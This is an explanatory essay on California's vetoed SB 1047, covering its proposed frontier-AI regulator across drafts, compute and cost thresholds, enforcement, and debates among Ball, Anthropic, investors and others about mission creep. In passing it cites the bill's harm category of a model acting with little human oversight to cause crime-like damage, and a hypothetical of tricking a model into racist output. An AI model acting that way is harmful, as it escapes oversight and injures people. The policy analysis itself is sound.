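# Would a regulator of frontier AI models expand into broader AI regulation?

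## What would SB 1047's new regulator have been allowed to do?

SB 1047 was a 2024 California bill that would have required companies developing the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophes. Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced it, both houses of the legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Most drafts would also have created a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, to oversee the developers. A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time, and usually one of the most expensive to train.

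Critics of SB 1047 predicted mission creep, in which an office set up to prevent mass casualties would end up regulating AI in general. Defenders answered that the bill's definitions and cost thresholds would prevent this. The bill was vetoed, so the regulator never operated, and any assessment has to start from what the successive versions of the bill allowed.

Wiener introduced the bill on February 7, 2024, and the Senate passed it on May 21 by 32 votes to 1. One Assembly committee reworked the regulator in June, and a second approved the bill on July 2. The Assembly passed it on August 28 with 48 votes in favor, according to FastDemocracy's bill tracker, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). The Senate passed the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, and the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) noted his concerns about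 which models the bill covered.

### Duties, covered models and critical harms

The wording of developers' duties changed between drafts, but the outline stayed the same. Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer would have had to secure a model against theft and misuse before training it, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety and security protocol, which it would publish with sensitive passages redacted. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not have released the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. An outside auditor would have checked compliance every year from 2026,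 and the developer would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General.

Nearly all of this applied only to covered models. A new model was covered if it exceeded both a compute threshold of 10^26 arithmetic operations used in training and a cost threshold of $100 million, at average cloud-computing prices when training started. A developer could also produce a covered model by fine-tuning an existing covered model, which means training it further on additional data, if this used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), a staff analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, estimated in June 2024 that the most advanced models of the day were at roughly a tenth of the compute threshold. On that estimate, the bill would have covered no model then in existence.

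Critical harm was the bill's term for the disasters it addressed, and the final text had four categories:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, where a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it;
- casualties or damage on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, in ways that would be a crime if a person did them;
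- other grave harms to public safety and security "of comparable severity".

A harm counted only if a covered model, or a copy or modified version of one, caused or materially enabled it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count. The fourth category set a minimum severity but did not limit the kind of harm.

### The regulator in three versions

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) would have put the Division inside the Department of Technology, which oversees the state's own computing projects. Developers would have sent the Division their safety protocols, incident reports and yearly certifications of compliance. It would have reviewed the certifications, published summaries, and advised the Attorney General on possible violations. It would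 also have accredited outside parties to certify that developers met its standards, and described the kinds of AI incident that might justify a state of emergency.

The Division's strongest power was a less conspicuous one: it could issue guidance that some developers would have had to follow, which is close to a power to make rules. A developer that could not vouch in advance for a model's safety would have had to "implement all covered guidance", which included the Division's own guidance, industry best practice and guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body. The developer's safety protocol would also have had to meet any further criteria that the Division set in guidance for keeping dangerous models safe.

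Some of the Division's first tasks had little to do with catastrophe and extended beyond frontier models, though none let it compel anyone to act. It was to advise legislators, on request, about AI legislation of any kind, and to monitor "the functioning of markets for artificial intelligence models". Through an advisory committee on open-source AI, meaning models that anyone may freely modify and redistribute, it would contribute to evaluation guidelines for models without hazardous capabilities. The committee would also consider tax credits for developers of open-source models that the bill did not cover.

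*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis for an April 2 hearing, still listed advising legislators among the regulator's duties. The California Legislature's June 5 text of the bill no longer included that duty or market monitoring, and it added a $100 million cost threshold. The February draft had no cost threshold, and it also covered models likely to perform as well as a model above the compute threshold.

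The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made larger changes later in June. Its amendments moved the Division into the Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, and placed it under a new five-member Board of Frontier Models. The Governor would appoint three members, one each from academia, the AI industry and the open-source community, and each house of the legislature would appoint one.

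The Division gained two responsibilities in the move. It would issue regulations updating the compute thresholds for new models and for fine-tuning, first by January 2027 and then every year. It could not change the $100 million cost threshold. It would also accredit the auditors whom developers would have to use from 2028. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the Division could now "determine which entities are subject to the provisions of this bill" and how strictly to enforce compliance, so the committee created the Board to supervise it.

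The same amendments weakened the Division's guidance, which developers now had only to "consider". The June version therefore gave the Division more power than the spring version over which developers were covered, but less over what they did.

In both, the Division could charge fees, including one for filing a certification, up to the reasonable cost of its work. The fees went into a dedicated fund, which the Division could spend only after the legislature appropriated the money. The California Legislature's July 3 text kept this arrangement but dropped the accreditation of auditors, and left the Division to issue guidance on good auditing practice.

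Amendments in August, which the bill's supporters presented as streamlining, removed the Division, along with the fees and the fund. The final text kept the Board and enlarged it to nine members. The Governor would appoint five: one member from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety, and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The Speaker of the Assembly would appoint two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee would appoint two other members. No member, including the one from industry, could hold a financial interest in a company the Board regulated.

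The Government Operations Agency, not the Board, would have drafted the yearly updates to the compute thresholds, binding rules for audits, and guidance on preventing critical harms, but none of these could have taken effect without the Board's approval. The binding audit rules went further than the July version of the bill, which would have let the Division issue only guidance on audits. Protocols, compliance statements and incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler 2024), a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, described the amendments as centralizing both oversight and enforcement in that office.

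| Version | Body | Main powers | Funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring | Division in the Department of Technology | Guidance that developers had to implement; review of certifications; accreditation of outside certifiers | Fees up to the cost of the work, in a dedicated fund; spending only after an appropriation |
| June | Division in the Government Operations Agency, under a five-member Board | Yearly updates of the compute thresholds from 2027; accreditation of mandatory auditors; guidance that developers had to consider | Same as in spring |
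| Final | Government Operations Agency, with a nine-member Board to approve its output; no Division | Yearly updates of the compute thresholds from 2027; binding audit rules; guidance that developers had to consider | No fees or dedicated fund |

### Enforcement, and the absence of a licence

In every version of the bill, the Attorney General enforced developers' duties by suing in court. The Division could advise on violations, but it could not fine or sue developers or order a model offline. Its advice might have mattered more under the February text, which required the Attorney General to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe that someone was violating the law. Later drafts let the Attorney General choose whether to sue.

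For a first violation, the penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for a later one, 30 percent. If that computing power cost $100 million, the maximum penalties would be $10 million and $30 million. Under the final text, the Attorney General could seek this penalty only if a violation had caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. Earlier versions did not have this condition. Kohler reported that some advocates complained the bill had been watered down, partly by new limits on legal action over inadequate precautions before any harm had occurred. Some such action was still possible, because the final text did not require harm for an injunction.

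No version required a state licence to train or release a model. Under the February text, the developer judged whether it could rule out hazardous capabilities and certified that judgment to the Division under penalty of perjury. The Division had no power to approve or refuse. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection stated in June that the bill "does not create a state-sponsored licensing regime for AI". This was accurate, but the committee's own amendments came closer to one than any other draft. From 2028, a developer would have needed a certificate of compliance from a private auditor accredited by the Division before it could use a covered model commercially or release it. The July 3 text replaced the certificate with a yearly audit, and no later version restored the requirement.

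### Three routes to a wider remit

A regulator's remit can widen in several ways, and different people have to act in each.

One way for the regulator to expand is to change who is covered. From June onward, SB 1047 explicitly allowed this through yearly regulations on compute thresholds. The bill first gave this power to the Division, and the final text gave it to the Government Operations Agency and the Board together. Orrick (2024), another law firm, told its clients in July that updated definitions "may expand the applicability of the bill". A regulator that lowered the compute threshold could cover more developers without changing the requirements for each.

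The regulator could also have expanded by using its existing powers over the same few companies for other purposes, without changing which models were covered. For example, its guidance on safety protocols might have come to recommend tests for political bias or estimates of job losses. The bill's final text tied the guidance to unreasonable risks of critical harm, so the regulator would have had to interpret "critical harm" more broadly, most easily through the definition's open-ended fourth category, or ignore the limit and wait for a court challenge.

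The legislature could also have given the body new powers. Lawmakers could have lowered the cost threshold, restored the Division, or given the Board an unrelated problem such as deepfakes or hiring software. Each change would have required a new act, passed by both houses and signed by the Governor. The body's work would then have spread beyond its founding purpose, though some people would hesitate to call that mission creep because elected politicians would have chosen it in public. A developer who objects to the wider remit may not care much whether the legislature or the regulator expanded it.

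The Assembly committee's analysts considered what would happen if training a model with 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million and such models proved capable of critical harms. The Division could not have brought these models under the law by updating the compute threshold, because they would still have fallen below the dollar threshold, which only the legislature could lower. The Division's discretion over the compute threshold was also limited. Its updates had to reflect technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to apply to the models that posed the greatest risk of enabling critical harms.

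## Why did critics expect the regulator to widen its remit?

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed SB 1047, was not reassured by limits written into a statute because he doubted that officials would keep to them. In June 2024 he published the essay *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. The essay used the Division as its example, but he meant the argument to cover any regulator of AI models, however well drafted its founding law was.

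### Ball's argument

Ball started from two assumptions that few people would dispute. The first was that over the next ten to twenty years, AI would probably threaten the livelihoods of organized groups with political influence, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers. The second was that regulators respond to pressure from such groups, whether it comes directly or through politicians.

Ball asked what the Division's staff would do all day. If people were using AI to make new bioweapons or launch $500 million cyberattacks, the FBI would step in and the Attorney General would sue, leaving the Division a small part. If nothing of the kind happened, the staff would receive certifications and file them. Either way, he argued, people in a new office would want to prove its value and would look for something to police. Ball somewhat underestimated the Division's work, since by the end of June it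 also had to accredit auditors and write yearly regulations.

Ball used schooling as an example. If many parents began to homeschool their children with AI, or moved them to private schools that used it to cut costs, public schools would lose pupils and lay off staff. The teachers' unions, which are very powerful in California, would demand action. Ball expected large general-purpose models to beat specialized ones, so the AI tutors would probably run on the same frontier models that the Division oversaw. Legislators and unions would then ask the state's experts on those models whether the tutors were biased, whether they followed the state curriculum, and what would happen if a child asked how to make a bomb.

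Ball conceded that the Division would have no statutory authority to investigate these questions, "at least not yet". Bias and curricula had nothing to do with critical harm, which also excluded bomb-making instructions that an ordinary person could find elsewhere.

But the Division would still have had the developers' safety paperwork, and the standard for judging it was vague. Developers had to give "reasonable assurance" about their models' dangers while experts disagreed about what good precautions were. An official who wanted to pressure a developer could nearly always find something to question. Ball imagined a strongly worded letter, then a subpoena for internal records, then perhaps a lawsuit, after which grateful legislators would give the Division more staff and wider powers in the next session. He thought it could also extend its reach by lowering the threshold for fine-tuned models.

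The Attorney General would have had to bring the lawsuit, but this is a limited safeguard because California's Attorney General is an elected politician whom a union can lobby directly. In court, the state would have had to argue about mass casualties, not curricula. Still, the June text let the state seek large penalties before any harm had occurred, and a developer might have made concessions on schooling just to end the dispute. This is the most plausible part of Ball's argument, because the pressure could have worked even if the state would have lost in court. The reward at the end is less plausible, because legislators would have had to choose to widen the regulator's remit themselves.

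All of this was hypothetical, and the essay named no regulator that had expanded this way. One reader compared it to California's environmental review law, which opponents of building projects have used to treat student noise as pollution. Ball agreed that general-purpose subjects are prone to this kind of stretching. But private opponents can sue under the environmental law, while under SB 1047 only the Attorney General could sue over safety precautions.

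A later paper, Ball (2025), *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, describes a closer case. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, calling the policy a "small yard, high fence". Smuggling and legal workarounds followed, and within about two years the administration had moved to regulating the spread of advanced chips and frontier models around the world. So narrow rules on AI can widen quickly, though here the cause was evasion and not a threatened profession. Ball also complains that Congress never properly funded the bureau enforcing the controls, which faced a possible budget cut in 2025. That fits poorly with the idea that legislators reward an agency for taking on more responsibilities.

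### The replies under his post

Several readers of Hyperdimensional accepted Ball's scenario but disputed his conclusion. One agreed that the Division would give in to pressure after a scandal, for example if someone tricked a commercial model into producing something grossly racist and an interest group played it up. But the reader argued that without an agency, politicians would pass a new law during the panic, and that this law would probably be broader and worse. Ball called this a reasonable concern, but thought industry and policy analysts could prepare for it at much lower cost than a permanent agency. The reader was not hopeful, arguing that in past panics over new media, it was usually the First Amendment that had stopped restrictive laws.

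It is hard to say which of them was right. A state with a frontier regulator might avoid passing a hasty law, or it might pass one anyway and give that regulator the new powers.

Another reader pointed out that the Division could also be pushed to do less. Teachers' unions have influence in Sacramento, but so do technology companies, which could lobby for a Division that did nothing and threaten to leave the state. Ball replied that leaving would not help, because the bill applied to anyone distributing a model in California. Another commenter noted that a company could still withhold its model from Californians, which would be expensive but would put real pressure on the state. Ball accepted the point about lobbying. He said regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, seemed likely when developers' fees would pay the Division's staff, and he considered it an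 equally serious risk. But a captured regulator may just as easily do too little as too much, so this concession makes a wider remit less certain. By 2025 he gave more weight to pressure for more regulation, arguing that technology companies had rarely lobbied for rules to keep out competitors and that many more groups had reasons to slow AI down.

A reader who supported SB 1047 granted nearly all of Ball's argument. The reader wrote that if catastrophic risks never materialized, bills like it would make the world worse by holding back useful technology, but that this was a reasonable tradeoff for protection if they did. Ball answered that he probably could not persuade someone who expected regulatory capture and accepted it. He was writing for people who thought the bill had little or no downside, and he believed that Wiener was one of them. Ball and the reader agreed about how the regulator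 would behave but disagreed about the odds of catastrophe.

One commenter asked what was wrong with the questions in the schooling example. A parent might well want to know whether an AI tutor was biased, and developers have a financial interest in cutting corners. This is a fair objection to Ball's tone, but it also gives a regulator another reason to look beyond catastrophic risks.

Asked how to avoid this dynamic, Ball said that the Attorney General or other law enforcement bodies should handle narrow interventions. He objected to "creating people who do nothing but work on regulating advanced AI models all day". He argued that California would have paid for two dozen "LLM police" if the catastrophes never came, and he expected politicians to give new powers to a federal agency if they did.

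### Ball's alternatives, and his view in 2026

Ball's 2025 paper proposed that government authorize several competing private bodies to certify AI developers. A developer could choose to have one of them check its precautions, and in return it would be protected from lawsuits over its customers' misuse of its models. He restated the case against a central regulator in terms of public choice economics, which studies officials and lobbyists as people with interests of their own. He argued that a single regulator would be one place where every threatened profession could lobby at once, for instance for a rule that a licensed human must review AI work in their field. His example of such a rule came from a Nevada bill, which shows that professions can also seek these rules directly from a legislature.

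Ball wrote that these pressures were likely under any approach, including his own, and that competition between private bodies would reduce them imperfectly. His scheme was meant for physical harm and loss of property, but he allowed that policymakers could add algorithmic bias if they extended the legal protection to cover it.

Three months later, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that rules should apply to large developers instead of particular models. A law might cover any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research and development, perhaps five to ten firms in the United States. They argued that training compute had become a poor guide to a model's capabilities. Their approach would keep small companies out more reliably than a compute threshold, but it would open more of each large company to inspection.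 Ball's own paper had suggested that such regulation could cover all of a firm's models, along with its business and research practices. A regulator with that mandate would start with broad powers and so have less need to stretch them.

His view of the risks shifted more than his view of regulators. Newer reasoning models impressed him, and in 2025 he supported SB 53, a successor to SB 1047 that requires developers to publish safety frameworks but creates no dedicated regulator. That September, he told 80,000 Hours, a careers organization with a podcast, that his big concern was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic". In comments under a May 2026 post in Hyperdimensional, he remained skeptical that AI would wipe out humanity, but called an AI-designed bioweapon a plausible way it could happen.

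In June 2026 Ball criticized an executive order that had set up nominally voluntary federal testing of frontier models. According to SmarterX's *The Government Says Its AI Testing Is Voluntary*, he argued that the order had become an involuntary licensing regime and that nobody knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. He accepted that the catastrophic risks were real. He proposed regulating the developers as companies and having private auditors check each one against its own safety framework. The government would certify the auditors but conduct no reviews itself.

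So he still opposed a government body that examines models, though he had become more willing to make oversight compulsory. His 2025 scheme was optional for developers. The federal bill he singled out in 2026 as closest to his vision would make verification mandatory for the most powerful models, according to a Washington Examiner opinion piece, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*. By then Ball also had a potential conflict of interest, because OpenAI had hired him to lead a policy team, as Dina (2026) reported that month in *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer*. By August his title there was Head of Strategic Futures, according to Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). SmarterX noted that he presented the essay as his own view, not the company's.

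Others had already used a version of his argument against him. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) objected that independent verifiers would monitor AI systems in use and recertify them after changes, which "pulls policy toward continuous oversight of model behavior". If the worry is about people whose whole job is to watch AI models, it applies to private auditors too.

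### Anthropic's letters and the end of the Division

Anthropic, which the Division would have regulated, was its most consequential critic in 2024. In a July 23 letter, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it would support SB 1047 only if the legislature amended it. The company described the mandate of the Division and the other enforcing agencies as "broad yet vague", because they would have to define standards in a fast-moving field with no established best practices. It said that many people reasonably worried that the Division, "depending on its opinions or political agenda", might end up harming startups and independent developers.

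Whereas Ball focused on incentives, Anthropic mainly argued that state officials would probably set the wrong standards because they had never built a frontier model and lacked the knowledge. The company had spent months writing its own safety policy and still found many ambiguities during its first product launch under it. It argued that enforcing flawed standards before any harm occurred would punish developers for departing from them.

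The company wanted deterrence through liability instead. Developers would have to publish a safety and security protocol, but they would decide what went into it. The state could act before any harm occurred only if a developer failed to publish or follow its protocol, made materially false statements about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. If shortcomings in a developer's protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. The letter said the Division was "no longer needed" because there would be no detailed standards to write or enforce in advance. The Government Operations Agency could take over the Division's one remaining job, adjusting the thresholds, but would only be allowed to raise them.

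Ball wanted nearly the opposite replacement. In his 2025 paper, he argued for shielding developers from liability for misuse, partly because juries would set the standard of care case by case, and partly because almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable. He pointed to another of Wiener's bills, from 2025, which would have let people sue fossil fuel companies over the Los Angeles wildfires. On this view, courts and plaintiffs can gradually expand liability, just as an agency can expand its remit.

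The August amendments made some of the changes Anthropic had requested. They removed the Division and narrowed pre-harm enforcement, but moved several of the Division's duties to the Government Operations Agency. The California Legislature's final text also kept the open-ended fourth category of critical harm, which Anthropic had called a "vague catch-all" and wanted deleted.

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on August 21, to Governor Newsom. It called the new version roughly halfway between the original bill and its own proposal, and said the benefits now "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It still worried about how the agency's optional guidance would interact with its binding audit rules. Developers could decline to follow an auditor's recommendations, but auditors had to assess compliance with every duty, including the loosely worded duty of "reasonable care". As best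 Anthropic could tell, this would not bring back unnecessary pre-harm enforcement, but it found the language ambiguous.

The final text gives some grounds for that caution. The binding rules were meant to cover the audit process, including its integrity and independence, not developers' precautions. But an auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke those rules could have faced civil penalties of up to $10 million for related violations. An auditor facing that risk might well have treated the agency's optional guidance as the safe standard to apply.

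Anthropic also noted that the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and called this "a vector for overreach". It urged the government to "resist the temptation to commandeer SB 1047's provisions to accomplish unrelated goals" if Newsom signed the bill. Anthropic leaned toward the bill but thought mission creep likely enough to warn the Governor about it. It expected the burdens to be manageable if the state implemented the law judiciously.

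### Was the Division abolished in name only?

Brian Chau, a commentator who opposed the bill, thought the amendments had changed much less. He wrote in *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill* (From the New World) that the Division "was eliminated in name only" and that the legislature had renamed it the Board of Frontier Models. He accused the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that co-sponsored the bill, of misleading people by advertising the Division's elimination.

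This misdescribes the text. The Board had supervised the Division since June. The amendments abolished the Division, which had its own staff and fee income, and the California Legislature's final text did not transfer the Division's drafting work to the Board.

Chau's claim was stronger if he meant that the work had survived. State officials would still have updated the compute thresholds and written safety guidance, and their power over audits had grown since July. The Governor could also have appointed an executive officer to run the Board, so it could have done more than meet to vote.

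The new arrangement partly answered Ball's complaint about idle specialists, because officials in an existing agency have other work. But some of that work already concerned AI. For example, state law required the Secretary of Government Operations to evaluate the impact of deepfakes. The agency that would have issued guidance on catastrophes therefore already had broader responsibilities for AI.

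The amendments did less to protect Board members from political pressure. The final text required members to stay free of outside influence and take instructions from nobody, but it also let whoever appointed them, whether the Governor or legislative leaders, remove them at any time.

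## Who could have changed which models were covered?

Investors in AI startups had a more specific worry than Ball's. They expected SB 1047 to apply to small companies, either immediately or after the Division changed the thresholds. Whether that could have happened depends on who could change each threshold, and on arithmetic that neither side set out in full.

### The investors' letters and the replies

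Y Combinator, a startup incubator, sent two Assembly committee chairs a letter in June 2024 signed by more than 140 founders. The founders feared that vague language in the bill could lead to an accidental crackdown on their industry, according to Politico's *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024). They also warned that courts could apply the bill to "even pedestrian software", such as Google's search algorithm and social media recommendations.

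"Not even close," Wiener (2024) replied in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*. He was right about the result, but only because of the bill's thresholds. The bill defined AI as any machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence physical or virtual environments. A recommendation algorithm fits that definition, but it fell outside the bill because nobody was likely to spend $100 million and use 10^26 operations to train one.

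Midha (2024), a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047* that a fixed compute threshold would soon cover many more models, because algorithms were improving and computing was getting cheaper. Only cheaper computing supports that conclusion, because it lets smaller companies afford 10^26 operations. Better algorithms let them match an older model with fewer operations, which leaves the new model below the threshold.

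Midha thought the cost threshold had the same flaw. He said nobody knew whether to count salaries, data or earlier training runs. The June text ruled out salaries and data by counting only the cost of the computing power used to train the model, at cloud rates. It was less clear about earlier runs.

In a longer letter to Wiener in August, a16z (2024) called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless", arguing that even early-stage startups routinely had higher training costs. Its evidence was that several startups had raised more than $100 million from investors, which doesn't show that they spent that much on computing power for a single model. Some well-funded startups might have, and the bill would have covered them. Wiener's claim that it applied to "only large labs, not startups" was therefore true only if a company that can spend $100 million on one model does not count as a startup.

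The letter's main complaint about the regulator was that, from 2027, the Division could change the thresholds with "no requirements or guardrails", which gave it "far too much unchecked discretion". a16z saw no guarantee that the Division would limit its own authority over startups.

Wiener had already defended this power as useful flexibility. When Y Combinator objected that 10^26 operations might be a poor measure of future models' risks, he agreed that the concern was reasonable. He answered that the Division could adjust the number, with advice from academics, industry and open-source developers.

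The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, which had added the power, described the Division's discretion as "considerably constrained". The Division had to consider the scientific literature, widely accepted standards, how much computing had gone into models already identified as likely to cause critical harm, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of outside groups. Only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

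So a16z was wrong that there were no requirements. It cited only the section defining a covered model, but the criteria were in a separate section on the Division's duties. Those criteria were loose enough to support a change in either direction, though. The committee pointed out that the European Union used a comparable threshold of 10^25 operations. If the Division had wanted to cut California's threshold to a tenth, it could have cited the EU's as a widely accepted international standard.

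### A new model that costs $50 million

The bill set thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million in training costs, which works out to $1 per 10^18 operations. At that price, a startup that spent $50 million on training would get 5 × 10^25 operations, so its model would fall below both thresholds. If the Division had then cut the compute threshold to 10^25 or any lower number, the model would still have been exempt, because a new model had to exceed both thresholds to be covered.

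Wiener and the committee had the stronger argument about new models, because the Division would have had no way to cover cheap ones.

It could still have covered additional expensive models if computing had cost more than the bill's ratio implied. The table shows how a lower compute threshold would have changed coverage at three computing prices.

| Price of 10^18 operations | Cost of a 10^26 training run | Operations that $100 million buys | Effect of lowering the compute threshold below 10^26 |
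|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $200 million | 5 × 10^25 | Covers more new models, down to 5 × 10^25 operations |
| $1 | $100 million | 10^26 | None |
| $0.50 | $50 million | 2 × 10^26 | None |

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supported the bill, expected the last row to apply. In *Guide to SB 1047*, he was very confident that 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million by January 2027, when the first update was due. If so, the regulator could have exempted more new models by raising the compute threshold, but lowering it would not have brought any more models under the bill.

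Falling computing prices keep some powerful models below the bill's $100 million threshold, as the committee's analysts had foreseen, but rising spending brings others above it. a16z cited an estimate that the computing power used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year. If the price per operation halves every two years, roughly the pace of Moore's Law, which a16z also cited, spending per model grows about 2.9-fold a year. A developer that starts at $10 million then passes $100 million in a little over two years. The bill would cover more developers without any official deciding that it should. But a company that keeps its budget at $50 million would stay below the threshold, however cheap computing becomes.

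a16z compared the thresholds to export controls from the 1990s, which restricted "supercomputers" less powerful than a modern smartphone. That is a good argument against a compute threshold on its own. The cost threshold prevents the same outcome, because whatever becomes cheap enough for everyone drops out. The bill also counted total operations in training, not speed. By a16z's figure an iPhone 14 performs 15.8 trillion operations a second, and one phone would need about 200,000 years to reach 10^26.

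Engine (2024), a startup advocacy group, predicted that regulators would raise or lower the thresholds as technology improved. It wrote that raising them to keep up with the frontier would make the law affect more companies over time. This seems wrong, since a higher threshold can only exempt models. In Engine's other scenario, regulators would gradually lower the thresholds. Engine compared this to the federal income tax, which came to cover far more people than it did at first, although Congress made that change, not the tax collectors.

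### A fine-tune that costs $100,000

The defenders' case was weak on fine-tuned models. a16z correctly objected that the bill, as then written, applied to fine-tuning "regardless of training costs". A company that reached the fine-tuning threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations took on all of a developer's duties, whatever it had spent.

The bill's initial threshold for fine-tuning was 3 × 10^25 operations, which cost $30 million at the bill's ratio of operations to dollars, so few startups would have been covered at first. At the same ratio, a $100,000 fine-tune uses about 10^23 operations. But from January 2027 the Division could have reset the threshold. If it had cut the threshold more than 300-fold, to below 10^23, a company that spent $100,000 on fine-tuning would have needed a safety protocol, yearly certifications and eventually an audit.

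The committee's own reasoning pointed toward a much lower threshold. Its analysts noted that a model's behavior begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's original training at 13 trillion tokens. If computing scales with the number of tokens, the fine-tuning takes about one part in 65 million of the computing used in the original training. For a $100 million model, that is about $1.50. A change in behavior is far less serious than a critical harm, and the analysts did not propose any such threshold. But they expected evidence to emerge about how little fine-tuning could make a safe model unsafe, and they wanted the Division to be able to act on it.

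Lowering the fine-tuning threshold would also have shifted responsibility from the original developer to companies that fine-tuned its model. The original developer was responsible for modified versions until somebody fine-tuned one past the threshold, and the analysts doubted that any developer could guarantee the safety of such a wide range of versions. The largest AI companies would therefore have had a reason to ask for a lower threshold, to the detriment of startups that built on their models. This route to expansion is more specific than a regulator's general desire for more power, and the investors did not mention it in any of their letters.

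Wiener's replies were unclear about which models the bill covered. In July he wrote that it covered only models costing over $100 million, but in the same letter he mentioned "massive amounts of compute" spent on fine-tuning. On August 11, in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener 2024), he told Representative Zoe Lofgren, a critic of the bill, that it also covered derivative models "overhauled at significant expense". That described the initial threshold fairly, but the bill did not yet require the expense to remain significant after 2027.

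a16z overstated its side too. It claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law, because the bill set no threshold for derivatives. Modified copies did count as derivatives, but the duties fell on the developer, and the June text reserved that word for whoever trained the covered model or fine-tuned it past the threshold. The firm also counted at least three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations. Those were models trained from scratch, to which the fine-tuning threshold did not apply.

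The August amendments closed most of the gap. Anthropic had proposed that fine-tuning should create a new covered model only if it cost at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original model's cost, whichever was greater. The legislature adopted only the $10 million threshold. For a model that cost $1 billion, Anthropic's version would have exempted any fine-tune costing less than $100 million, while the final text could cover one costing $40 million.

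Under the final text, the $100,000 fine-tune cost too little for its maker to count as a developer, and the regulator could not change that. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* says that a person who fine-tunes a model with less than $10 million of computing "has no obligations under the bill".

The Government Operations Agency would still have had some discretion above that floor. At the bill's ratio, $10 million buys 10^25 operations, so the agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold from 3 × 10^25 to 10^25 operations and covered fine-tunes costing between $10 million and $30 million. Mowshowitz presumed that falling prices would remove this option by 2027, but the price of compute would have had to fall to a third of what the bill's ratio implies. In any case, few startups spend $10 million fine-tuning one model.

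### What the final text left open

Despite Anthropic's request, the California Legislature let the agency move the compute thresholds down as well as up. It also loosened one of the criteria for the updated definition, which in June had to apply to models posing the "greatest risk" of enabling critical harms, by changing the phrase to "significant risk" in the final text. Any number of models can meet that criterion, rather than just the few that pose the greatest risk at any time.

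The agency had to base its updates on the risk of critical harm, so a broad reading of the open-ended fourth category of such harm could have supported a lower compute threshold. Courts also had to interpret the act liberally to achieve its purposes. Neither provision affected the dollar amounts, which would have risen each year with consumer prices.

In NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), eight trade and policy groups argued that the "average market price" of cloud computing was almost impossible to determine, because large customers negotiate their own terms and discounts, and that this left developers "subject to regulatory whim". Coverage was ambiguous for models near the $100 million threshold, and a developer that paid a discounted $70 million might have had to argue about whether the market price was above it. But the final text let the developer make the estimate,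 provided it was reasonable. It gave the agency no power to set the price, and a dispute would have gone to court.

One provision of the final text extended beyond covered models. Employees of a covered developer could report to the Attorney General that any AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The state might have learned about dangerous smaller models from these reports, though the bill gave it no new power over them.

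Legislators could have changed any of this with an ordinary bill, but they might not have needed SB 1047's regulator to regulate AI more broadly. When Lofgren complained that SB 1047 neglected misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes, Wiener replied that the legislature usually deals with such problems one bill at a time. The session had begun with more than 50 bills on AI, and about 30 were still under consideration. Legislators clearly faced pressure for wider regulation in 2024, but they were responding with separate bills.

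### The veto

Newsom's stated objection was nearly the opposite of the investors'. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that the bill could give the public a false sense of security by regulating only the largest and most expensive models, because "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous." He also faulted it for ignoring whether a system was used in high-risk environments or for critical decisions, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported.

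This is some evidence for Ball's view of political pressure. Newsom would have appointed most of the Board, and the agency that would have written the updates was part of his administration. If he had signed the bill and kept the same opinion, he might well have wanted the agency to look at smaller models. But the cost threshold would have prevented the agency from making them covered models, so he would have had to go back to the legislature.

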